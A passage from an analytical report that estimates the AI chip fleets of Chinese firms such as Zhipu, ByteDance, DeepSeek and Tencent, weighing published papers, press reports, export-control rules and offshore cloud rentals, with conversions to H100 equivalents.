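- 8-bit operations: 100,000 P ÷ 1.979 P per H100 ≈ 50,500 H100s

The 30 billion yuan is about $4.5 billion, or $44,000 per H100 if Zhipu's executives meant 16-bit operations and $89,000 if they meant 8-bit. They probably meant 16-bit, because the lower price is closer to what a chip costs with its share of the server and network. Either way, the hypothetical fleet would be several times larger than the one estimated from Zhipu's 2025 accounts.

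Zhipu's recent shortage of computing power is also evidence against a fleet of that size. Demand for its models grew tenfold after it released GLM-5 in February 2026. 吕 reports that Zhipu used up almost all its spare computing power within about a week and had to temporarily stop selling its main coding product. After Zhipu raised $5 billion in September, its executives said computing supply was no longer the main short-term limit on revenue, but they didn't say how much of the new capacity would use Nvidia chips.

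Zhipu and MiniMax both raised prices for access to their models because demand was strong and computing capacity was short, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

### Clusters named in technical papers

Engineering papers give exact chip counts because results such as training speed mean little without them. ByteDance has published the best-known Chinese examples. In 2024, researchers from the company and Peking University published the MegaScale paper, which describes training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia chips. The paper also reports that ByteDance's largest cluster for training language models in September 2023 had more than 10,000 chips of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and A800, and that the company was building clusters of Hopper chips.

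A cluster of 12,288 A100s or A800s equals about 3,900 H100e. The paper therefore shows that ByteDance could use at least that much computing power at the time. It doesn't set a maximum, because ByteDance needed other chips to run its chatbot, recommend videos and train other models, and some of those chips were probably in other data centres. Omdia's count for 2024 alone is 19 times the cluster's size.

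The training cluster a company discloses can be a small fraction of the chips it buys. Meta, whose purchases are better known than those of Chinese companies, trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to about 16,000 H100s in 2024. Omdia estimates that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips that year, so the cluster Meta described equaled about 7% of those purchases.

The size of the cluster can also reflect the experiment rather than the company's resources. A later ByteDance paper, on a training system called MegaScale-MoE, reports tests on 1,440 Hopper chips. The engineers needed fewer chips for that test, so the drop of almost 90% from the earlier paper does not mean that ByteDance's fleet shrank. Another ByteDance paper from 2025 describes a single training job that ran for three months on 9,600 chips.

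The clusters described in different papers can't safely be added together, because the same chips may appear in more than one paper. A start-up that rented its cluster may also have returned the chips when training ended, so the cluster's size can't be assumed to be a minimum for the company's fleet the following year.

Some papers describe a system's design rather than what the company installed. Alibaba's engineers wrote in 2024 that one unit of their HPN network could connect about 15,000 chips, but Alibaba could have filled one unit, several, or only part of one.

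#### The start-ups' figures

MiniMax reported in January 2025 that it had trained its MiniMax-01 model on a number of H800s that varied between 1,500 and 2,500. It used 512 chips for M1 later that year, but only for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by receiving rewards for good answers. The MiniMax-01 figure is therefore a better minimum for the company's resources at the time.

In its 2025 report on the Kimi K2 model, Moonshot names the H800 but doesn't give the number of chips. It says it could train on any multiple of 32 servers. With eight chips per server, the smallest possible cluster would have had 256 chips, though the real one was probably much larger.

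According to a paper from early 2025, Mooncake, the system that runs Moonshot's chatbot, operated across "thousands of nodes", and Moonshot used it on both A800 and H800 clusters. A node is usually one server, and those in the paper's tests had eight chips. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and every node had eight chips, Moonshot was using at least 16,000 chips for inference. These would equal about 5,000 H100e if all were A800s and 16,000 if all were H800s. The estimate depends on the vague word "thousands", but it is several times larger than most figures for training clusters at Chinese start-ups.

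StepFun, which develops models for text, images and video, reported in a 2024 paper that it had tested a training system on 1,172 chips. The best figure for 01.AI is 2,000 H100s, from Lee's account of Yi-Lightning. Lee said in 2023 that the company had stockpiled enough chips for about 18 months. It largely stopped training very large models in early 2025, so the 2,000 figure is a poor guide to its present needs. DeepSeek's published cluster is similar in size, at 2,048 H800s, but there is much more other evidence about its fleet.

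| Start-up | Best figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | About 18,000 chips | Average rented in 2025, inferred from costs; includes domestic chips |
| Moonshot | At least about 16,000 chips | Inference in early 2025, inferred from "thousands of nodes" |
| MiniMax | 1,500 to 2,500 H800s | One training run, published January 2025 |
| 01.AI | 2,000 H100s | One training run in 2024 |
| StepFun | 1,172 chips | One experiment in 2024 |

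The table doesn't rank the firms by computing power. The figures for Zhipu and Moonshot are larger partly because they cover many uses, while those for the other three each cover a single task. If MiniMax and StepFun had published the number of chips that serve their customers, their figures could be several times higher.

All of these figures describe 2025 or earlier, before the surge in demand that made Zhipu suspend sales. They are therefore more reliable as evidence of what these companies had then than as estimates for December 2026.

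### Incentives to overstate and understate

A company that wants to raise money has reason to appear well supplied with chips, since investors know it can't grow without them. Lau and Li made their remarks in November 2023, when shareholders feared that the new export rules would stop their companies' AI work. Executives of listed companies can face penalties for false statements, but a phrase such as "enough for a couple more generations" is too vague to prove false.

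Investors can also reward companies that appear to have few chips. MiniMax and 01.AI drew attention by reporting how cheaply they had trained their models. Both companies' figures covered one stage or run, and left out the cost of failed experiments and of other chips the companies were using. Zhipu can present a shortage of computing power as evidence of strong demand and a reason to buy its new shares. Its account is still believable, because it gave up sales by suspending a popular product.

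US export rules give companies a reason not to disclose some chips. In January 2025 the US government added Zhipu to its Entity List, so exporting American technology to the company requires a licence. In its annual results, Zhipu refers to "third-party computing power suppliers" and stresses its work with domestic chips. Naming an Nvidia cluster could draw US regulators' attention to a supplier. It could also annoy the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

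The same pressure may affect which chips companies name in published papers. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all named the H800, which they could have bought lawfully. If any of them also had smuggled chips, it would have had strong reason not to mention them. Lee's reference to H100s is unusual because Nvidia could not lawfully sell that chip in mainland China without a licence. He may have used the name loosely for H800s, or 01.AI may have rented H100s abroad, which US rules allowed at the time.

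These incentives make the clusters a company names a more reliable guide to the minimum it has than to its best hardware. A company gains little by claiming to have trained on 2,000 H800s if it used only 1,000, especially when other engineers can compare the claim with the model's size and training time, but it can much more easily leave out a second cluster.

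## DeepSeek and High-Flyer: estimates from 2,048 to 50,000 chips

Outsiders disagree more about DeepSeek's fleet than about any other Chinese company's. In early 2025, published figures ranged from 2,048 chips to 60,000. Much of the gap arises because some figures count one training cluster, while others count all the chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The rest comes from disagreement over whether DeepSeek has chips it has never acknowledged and whether High-Flyer could have paid for them.

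### The claims in order

High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before US export rules covered the chip, according to the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). This is the best-supported large number in the dispute. DeepSeek's engineers described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, Fire-Flyer 2, in a 2024 paper. In a 2025 supplement to a *Nature* article, the company also wrote that it had used A100s to prepare experiments for its R1 model. A Reuters story carried by CTV News calls this the first time DeepSeek acknowledged owning A100s, but the 2024 paper had already described the cluster.

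The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The paper states that this sum leaves out earlier research and experiments, but headlines presented it as the cost of developing the model.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the training-data supplier Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. Nvidia could not legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have needed smuggling on a very large scale or data centres abroad to have that many.

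On 31 January, Patel and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and said DeepSeek had "orders for many more" H20s. In *DeepSeek*, the German technology site heise gives the full breakdown, which totals 60,000 chips, including 30,000 H20s and High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s.

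heise suggests that Wang may have misunderstood a count of Hopper chips as a count of H100s. If so, Wang and SemiAnalysis did not arrive at 50,000 independently, and their agreement adds no evidence.

### What the SemiAnalysis mix is worth

The chips in the SemiAnalysis estimate differ greatly in strength, so the conversion to H100e cuts the total by more than half.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
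|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| All Hoppers | 50,000 | | 24,500 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,150 |
| All chips | 60,000 | | 27,600 |

The Hoppers amount to 49% of the computing power that Wang's claim implies. With the A100s, the figure is 55%.

The H20s make up 60% of the Hoppers but only 18% of their computing power, so whether DeepSeek had received them by January 2025 matters little for training. It matters much more for serving users, because 30,000 H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 36,000 H100s, nearly twice that of the H800s and H100s combined. Patel and colleagues describe the H20s as orders, but heise writes in its summary that DeepSeek has access to all 60,000 chips, which implies that the H20s were already installed.

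The estimate also covers both High-Flyer and DeepSeek. According to Patel and colleagues, the two share the chips, keep them at more than one location, and use them for trading, research, training and inference. DeepSeek's model developers could use only part of the 27,600 H100e at any time.

### Why a small training run fits a larger fleet

V3's training occupied its cluster for less than two months:

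2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

That is 16% of the chip-hours that the same cluster could supply in a year. DeepSeek could use the chips for other work during the rest of the year, and its researchers needed other chips for experiments while V3 was training. Patel and colleagues point out that multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs for long conversations, took months and many chip-hours to develop. The $5.576 million figure excludes the cost of all this other work.

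Serving V3 and R1 to users takes more chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek uses one group of 32 H800s to read users' prompts and another group of 144 to generate the answers. Each pair of groups needs 176 chips, and a popular service needs many pairs.

DeepSeek has published how many it used. In an account of its serving system from early March 2025, the company reported that V3 and R1 had occupied an average of about 227 servers over a day, and 278 at the peak. Each server had eight H800s:

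- Average: 226.75 × 8 = 1,814 chips
- Peak: 278 × 8 = 2,224 chips

DeepSeek therefore had at least 2,224 H800s, more than the V3 cluster contained. The true number could be close to that minimum, because the company switched servers from inference to research at night, when fewer people used its chatbot.

Training R1 took far fewer chips than training V3. DeepSeek's *Nature* supplement reports 80 hours on 512 H800s, according to CTV News, or about 41,000 chip-hours. The reported cost of $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each, so it must also cover other stages. Both totals are far below V3's 2.788 million chip-hours.

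This disclosure weakens one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. Patel and colleagues had inferred that DeepSeek omitted R1's computing needs from its original paper because they would reveal a larger fleet. The V3 cluster could easily have handled the computing that DeepSeek later reported, although the reported figures may leave out failed experiments.

Meta's Llama 3 cluster equaled 7% of the chips Meta bought in 2024. If V3's cluster of 2,048 chips made up the same share of DeepSeek's Hoppers, DeepSeek would have had about 29,000. But Meta needs chips for social networks with billions of users, and DeepSeek has no comparable business. A run on 2,048 chips is equally compatible with a fleet of 5,000 or 50,000.

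### Which chips have independent support

The H800s are the least controversial of DeepSeek's Hopper chips. DeepSeek names them in its papers, and Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports on a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, who wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support for using H800s.

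The number of chips is less certain than their type. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 116,000 H800s to all Chinese customers. Ten thousand would be almost 9% of that total, a large share for one hedge fund. Omdia's 2023 counts for the four hyperscalers already exceed Epoch's total, so adding 10,000 for DeepSeek makes the two sets of estimates harder to reconcile.

The 10,000 H100s are the most disputed part. heise attributes them to the grey market. According to CTV News, US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the export controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used H800s, not H100s. Both the officials and Nvidia had a stake in the dispute, since large-scale smuggling would be an argument for tighter controls on Nvidia's sales.

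DeepSeek's engineering is weak evidence that it did not have the H100s. The V3 team worked hard to keep chips from waiting for one another's data. According to heise, it set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage data transfers. The H800's main handicap is slow communication between chips, so this effort suggests that the team had no large H100 cluster to use instead. But the same techniques also help on H100s, and High-Flyer could have kept H100s at another site.

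DeepSeek's job advertisements promised access to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek was competing for researchers, so it had reason to round up, and the A100s alone would account for 10,000 GPUs.

The size of the fleet in early 2025 therefore depends on which chips an estimator accepts:

| Version of the fleet | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's claim | 50,000 | 50,000 |
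| SemiAnalysis, including the A100s | 60,000 | 27,600 |
| The same, without the H20s | 30,000 | 23,200 |
| The same, without the H20s and H100s | 20,000 | 13,200 |
| Chips that DeepSeek has described: 10,000 A100s and 2,224 H800s | 12,224 | 5,400 |

Removing the H20s halves the number of chips but lowers the computing power by only 16%. Removing the H100s as well lowers it by a further 10,000 H100e, so the dispute over smuggling affects the estimate much more than the doubt about orders does.

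### Whether High-Flyer could have paid

Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. Glenn Luk, an investor who writes about the Chinese economy, criticised the estimate because the cost totals in SemiAnalysis's table left out the H100 column. He also argued that High-Flyer could hardly have spent $1.6 billion on servers when it earned perhaps $70 million a year in management fees.

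#### The missing column

Epoch AI's prices allow a check on the first point. At about $12,200 for an A100 or H20, $30,000 for an H800 and $25,600 for an H100, the chips alone would cost:

- Without the H100s: $122 million + $300 million + $366 million = $788 million
- With the H100s: $788 million + $256 million ≈ $1.04 billion

Accelerators usually account for most of the cost of an AI server. They would make up 65% of the $1.6 billion if that total includes the H100s, and 49% if it doesn't. The first share is more typical, so the total probably includes them. SemiAnalysis may have corrected the total after publication, or it may have assumed higher server prices and still left the H100s out. In the second case, the true cost would be about $2 billion, which would strengthen Luk's second objection.

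An error in adding up the costs suggests that nobody checked the table carefully before publication. It doesn't show that the chip counts are wrong, because SemiAnalysis calculated the costs from them.

#### The fund's income

The second objection is more serious. At $70 million a year, High-Flyer would need 23 years of management fees to pay $1.6 billion, even before operating costs. If SemiAnalysis is right, the fund must have had other sources of money.

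The bill due by January 2025 was smaller, however. Dividing the $1.6 billion in proportion to Epoch's chip prices gives these approximate amounts:

| Chips | Share of the $1.6 billion | When High-Flyer would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | $190 million | 2021 |
| 10,000 H800s | $460 million | Late 2022 to 2023 |
| 10,000 H100s | $390 million | 2022 to 2024, if it bought them |
| 30,000 H20s | $560 million | From 2024, partly after January 2025 |

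The H800s and H100s together would have cost about $850 million between 2022 and 2024. Three years of management fees would cover $210 million of that, leaving $640 million.

Retained profits are the most obvious source for the rest. Hedge funds usually charge a performance fee as well as a management fee, often 20% of the gains they make for clients. If High-Flyer's $70 million represents a fee of 1%, it managed about $7 billion. It would then have needed gains of this size:

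$640 million ÷ (20% × $7 billion) ≈ 46% over three years, or about 15% a year

That is possible for a successful trading firm, but Chinese share prices fell in 2022 and 2023, and the calculation excludes salaries, tax and electricity. If High-Flyer bought the H800s but no H100s, the gap shrinks to $250 million, which gains of 18% over the three years would cover. High-Flyer could also have saved profits from before 2022. It publishes no accounts that would show how much money it had.

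DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could have used personal wealth to buy more chips, but only cash he had already taken out of High-Flyer or could borrow against his stake in it. Much of a fund owner's wealth is the value of the fund itself. An estimate that adds High-Flyer's future profits to the value of Liang's stake counts the same money twice.

Renting would reduce the upfront cost. At $2 an hour, 10,000 H100s cost $175 million a year, which is less than half their estimated purchase price but two and a half times the management fees. Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, which makes large-scale renting before 2025 less likely. Amanda Liang's DIGITIMES article *DeepSeek hiring points to AI infrastructure ambitions beyond rented compute* (2026) presents the company's recruitment in June 2026 as a move away from rented computing, which implies that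 it was renting some by then.

Sharing chips with High-Flyer makes the spending on them easier to justify, though it doesn't lower their price. If the chips helped High-Flyer trade profitably, its clients' gains paid for hardware that DeepSeek could also use. Sharing also leaves less computing power for DeepSeek's models.

Luk's argument therefore makes it doubtful that High-Flyer had paid for all 60,000 chips by January 2025, but it doesn't rule out 20,000. Patel and colleagues are more confident of a smaller sum, writing that DeepSeek's GPU investments exceeded $500 million. That could be true even if DeepSeek had no H100s or H20s, because 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H800s would cost about $650 million with their servers.

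### Blackwell chips and the V4 models

By the end of 2025 the dispute had moved to newer chips. In December The Information reported, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips to develop its next major model. They said intermediaries installed servers in countries that could legally buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the equipment first passed inspection by server developers.

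Nvidia answered that it had seen no substantiated evidence of "phantom" data centres built to deceive it. ICTbusiness' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia* quotes a spokesperson who called such smuggling far-fetched but said Nvidia pursues every tip.

In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to the Reuters story in Arab News. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reports that the official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips and to say publicly that it had used Huawei's.

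DeepSeek released the model in April 2026 in two sizes, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports that V4-Pro outperformed all earlier open models on tests of reasoning. Anyone can download the weights of both models, so outsiders could look for evidence of the hardware without DeepSeek's cooperation.

#### Evidence in the weights

A model's weights start as random-looking numbers that a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. These numbers depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and traces of them survive training. For *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), Will DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these traces.

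V3's weights match a Hopper chip, the type DeepSeek had disclosed using. V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. DePue also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was correct every time. For V4-Flash, he reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only alternative he had found, specially configured AMD hardware.

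The pattern is much stronger evidence than an unnamed official's statement, but it shows only which kind of chip created the initial weights. DeepSeek very probably trained the models on the same hardware, though it could have switched. The method can't show where the chips were, who owned them or how DeepSeek gained access. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad, so the evidence doesn't confirm the official's claim about Inner Mongolia.

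Unemployment Labs also estimates how many chips each training run needed. The calculation multiplies the number of weights that the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens and by six, the approximate number of operations per weight and token. It then divides by the speed of the chips, assuming that they reach 35% of their peak. V3 provides a test, because DeepSeek published all the inputs:

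- Operations: 6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴
- Speed per H800: 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 35% ≈ 346 trillion
- Chip-hours: 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 346 trillion ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.64 million

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, so the method works well for V3. The number of chips is less certain for the V4 models because DePue had to assume how long each run lasted.

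| Model | Best estimate of Blackwell chips | Range | H100e, best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2,500–3,750 |
| V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 5,000–6,250 |

The last column uses a ratio of 2.5 H100e per chip. The two models began on different kinds of chip, so adding the estimates probably doesn't count any chip twice. The sum of 3,000 to 4,000 chips agrees with The Information's "several thousand" and equals about 7,500 to 10,000 H100e, at least three and a half times the V3 cluster. But if DeepSeek rented the chips for one run after the other, it may never have had all of them at once.

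As with V3, these figures cover only the final training runs. They also can't simply be added to SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate, since DeepSeek may have sold, retired or stopped renting some of its older chips.

### The plan for 160,000 Huawei chips

The largest chip count now reported for DeepSeek is of Huawei chips, not Nvidia ones. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT accelerators at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) adds that these chips would use only part of the site's eventual capacity.

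Huawei has announced a peak of about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for this generation, roughly half the H100's. The planned cluster would therefore equal about 81,000 H100 equivalents, almost three times SemiAnalysis's figure for DeepSeek and High-Flyer's entire Nvidia fleet in 2025.

Huawei has other customers to supply and could take more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order. A shortage of advanced memory and other components limits its output of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report. DeepSeek was also still negotiating with investors to raise billions of dollars for its infrastructure.

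DeepSeek intends to use Huawei's 950DT chips for inference. Huawei also designed them for training, but one of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plan to train models on them. According to Sizov, DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but still relied on Nvidia chips for training.

Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The two reports are compatible if he meant a different Huawei chip, or if DeepSeek changed its plans for the 950DT. He also had reason to sound optimistic, because investors would worry about a company that depended on chips it could not lawfully import.

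Even if DeepSeek uses the Huawei chips only for inference, they could free Nvidia chips for training. Serving V3 and R1 used up to 2,224 H800s in early 2025, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

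## Chips that Chinese firms use outside China

DeepSeek may have trained its V4 models on Blackwell chips in a foreign data centre. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly used chips abroad too, usually by renting them from a cloud company. US rules largely allowed such rentals until November 2026.

These offshore chips can outweigh a much larger domestic fleet because most of Nvidia's official sales in China were H20s:

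2.5 H100e per B200 ÷ 0.15 H100e per H20 ≈ 17 H20s per B200

About 90,000 B200s would match the computing power of all 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold in China. About 14,000 B200s would match ByteDance's 230,000 Hopper chips from 2024, if those were all H20s. The B200's advantage is much smaller for serving chatbot users, because it has only about twice the memory bandwidth of an H20.

### ByteDance's B200s in Norway

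The best-documented offshore cluster is at Glomfjord in Norway, where the British cloud company Nscale runs a data centre. In September 2026 Nscale filed a prospectus to list its shares in New York. The prospectus didn't name Nscale's largest customer, but the company had attached a $105 million loan agreement to an earlier draft of its registration documents. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the loan paid for 2,304 B200s and that the agreement names a cloud contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd.

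Neither document mentions ByteDance. The chip count comes from a legal document, but it was the Financial Times that identified Spring, the chips' user, as a ByteDance subsidiary. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) also links the two companies, but it followed the Financial Times report and isn't independent confirmation.

Nscale's revenue is consistent with the count of 2,304 chips. Spring reportedly provided $24 million of Nscale's $33 million in revenue in 2025. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $24 million would pay for that many chips for nearly five months, which fits a loan first signed that June.

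The count may be too low for 2026. Nscale's largest customer provided about $73 million in revenue in the first half of the year, or 52% of Nscale's total of $140.6 million. Renting 2,304 chips around the clock for that amount would mean paying more than $7 per chip-hour, which is implausibly high. If the customer was still ByteDance, it was probably renting more chips, perhaps 5,600 at $3 per chip-hour. But Nscale doesn't name the customer, and it has since signed large deals with other companies, including Microsoft.

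Earlier reports suggested a much bigger project. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Nscale was trying to raise about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance. GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play* put the expected contract at $2 billion and reported ByteDance's warning that this figure might be overstated. At $3 an hour per chip, $2 billion would rent about 15,000 chips for five years, more than six times the number in the loan agreement.

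### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance's largest publicly reported order for offshore chips is with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the two firms planned to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with 36,000 B200s in total. That is 72 chips per system, the number in Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks. The cluster would provide about 90,000 H100e, and Nvidia said it was legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

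Aolani had installed only a small part of this when the plan became public. The 36,000 chips would cost about $2.5 billion, but a company spokesperson said Aolani was then operating about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The article's headline describes the chips as already deployed.

The $100 million can be converted into computing power in two ways:

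- If it was all B200s at the planned cluster's price: $100 million ÷ $69,400 ≈ 1,440 chips, or 3,600 H100e
- If it was all H100s at Epoch AI's price: $100 million ÷ $25,600 ≈ 3,900 chips, or 3,900 H100e

At least some of the chips were H100s, which Aolani had leased to ByteDance since February 2025, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). Aolani was operating about 4% of the computing power it planned to add, and some of that may have served customers other than ByteDance.

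### The Oracle cluster in Johor

The largest offshore cluster linked to ByteDance is also the hardest to attribute. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit ByteDance's partnership with the American company Oracle with making Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, the world's second-largest AI hub. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, reportedly forecast that the partners' largest cluster in Southeast Asia might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be roughly 625,000 H100e, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100e because it is about as fast as the B200 in 8-bit arithmetic.

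One site in Johor is about the right size. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, updated in October 2026, estimates that this data centre hosts H100s and B300s with the combined computing power of 584,000 H100s. Depending on the mix, that would be between about 234,000 chips, if all were B300s, and 584,000, if all were H100s.

Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown and doesn't link the site to Oracle or ByteDance. The similar size and location make the connection plausible, but Oracle could have several sites in Johor, and Nusajaya could have several tenants.

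Epoch's figure is also an estimate rather than a count of chips. It is based on company disclosures, satellite and drone images of cooling equipment, and assumptions about how much power each chip needs. The estimate would be too high if some of the halls were still partly empty. It could also be too low for the whole campus, because Epoch leaves out three older buildings.

### Tencent and Alibaba

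Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). These would provide 37,500 H100e, nearly four times the computing power of the roughly 10,000 H200s that Tencent had reportedly received on the mainland by August 2026. The price is $80,000 per chip, which would rent one for about three years at $3 an hour, so the reported cost and chip count are consistent.

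No comparable count exists for Alibaba. According to TechSpot, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, which they leased from non-Chinese operators. The report does not include a chip count.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware overseas, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent's budget could buy about 65,000 B200s at the price of the Aolani cluster, or rent about 170,000 for a year at $3 an hour each. These are estimates of what the budget could cover, not of chips Tencent has, and the company is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget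 to Chinese suppliers.

### Planned and running capacity in late 2026

| Cluster | Chips | H100e | Owner of the chips | Reported user | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 5,800 | Nscale | ByteDance | Earned rent in 2025 |
| Aolani's existing hardware, Malaysia | 1,400 to 3,900, inferred from its value | 3,600 to 3,900 | Aolani | ByteDance, at least in part | Running in March 2026 |
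| Aolani's Blackwell cluster, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Aolani | ByteDance | Planned in March 2026 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 234,000 to 584,000, depending on the mix | 584,000 | Unknown | Unknown; possibly ByteDance through Oracle | Running |
| Japanese provider's cluster | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Japanese cloud provider | Tencent | Contract signed in December 2025 |

Other projects are too vague to count. Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok infrastructure project in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). At Nusajaya's estimated cost of $17.9 billion for 584,000 H100e, that sum would buy about 800,000 H100e. But TikTok also needs ordinary servers to store and deliver videos, and approval doesn't mean it has installed anything. In November ByteDance was still considering a second phase of its data centre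 in Brazil, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

Many of the planned chips may never arrive. The US rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for some American-owned operators, which might help Oracle bring in chips for other customers. But the separate licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese firms applies worldwide. Its limit is 12 million TPP, and even the Norwegian cluster is about seven times that size. Dividing the chips among several sites may not avoid the limit, because the rule treats linked data centres as one.

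Yicai Global reports that Nvidia has told server makers it will temporarily stop shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. Chinese firms may still be able to use the chips they already use there, because existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. A count for December 2026 can therefore include running clusters, but they may no longer be available in spring 2027.

The rule's effects also suggest that start-ups depend on offshore chips. Zhipu has fallen behind schedule on its next major model, and Moonshot has warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne. Neither report includes a chip count. Zhipu's 2025 costs imply that it used roughly 18,000 chips, some of which may have been abroad.

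### Estimates for China as a whole

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users can remotely access between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100 equivalents, with a median of 1,026,000. The figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation that adds up possible sizes for each known group of clusters.

The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor contributes the most uncertainty. ChinaTalk's other inputs, based on tender documents and other reports, cover Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. The ranges are narrower where the number of chips is known, as with the Chinese company INF Tech.

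ChinaTalk then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. If the known clusters came to 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. There is little evidence for choosing between them. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

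King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from press reports of Chinese companies renting chips. For the upper figure, King starts with all the major American AI chips sold worldwide and removes those that Chinese customers could not have rented:

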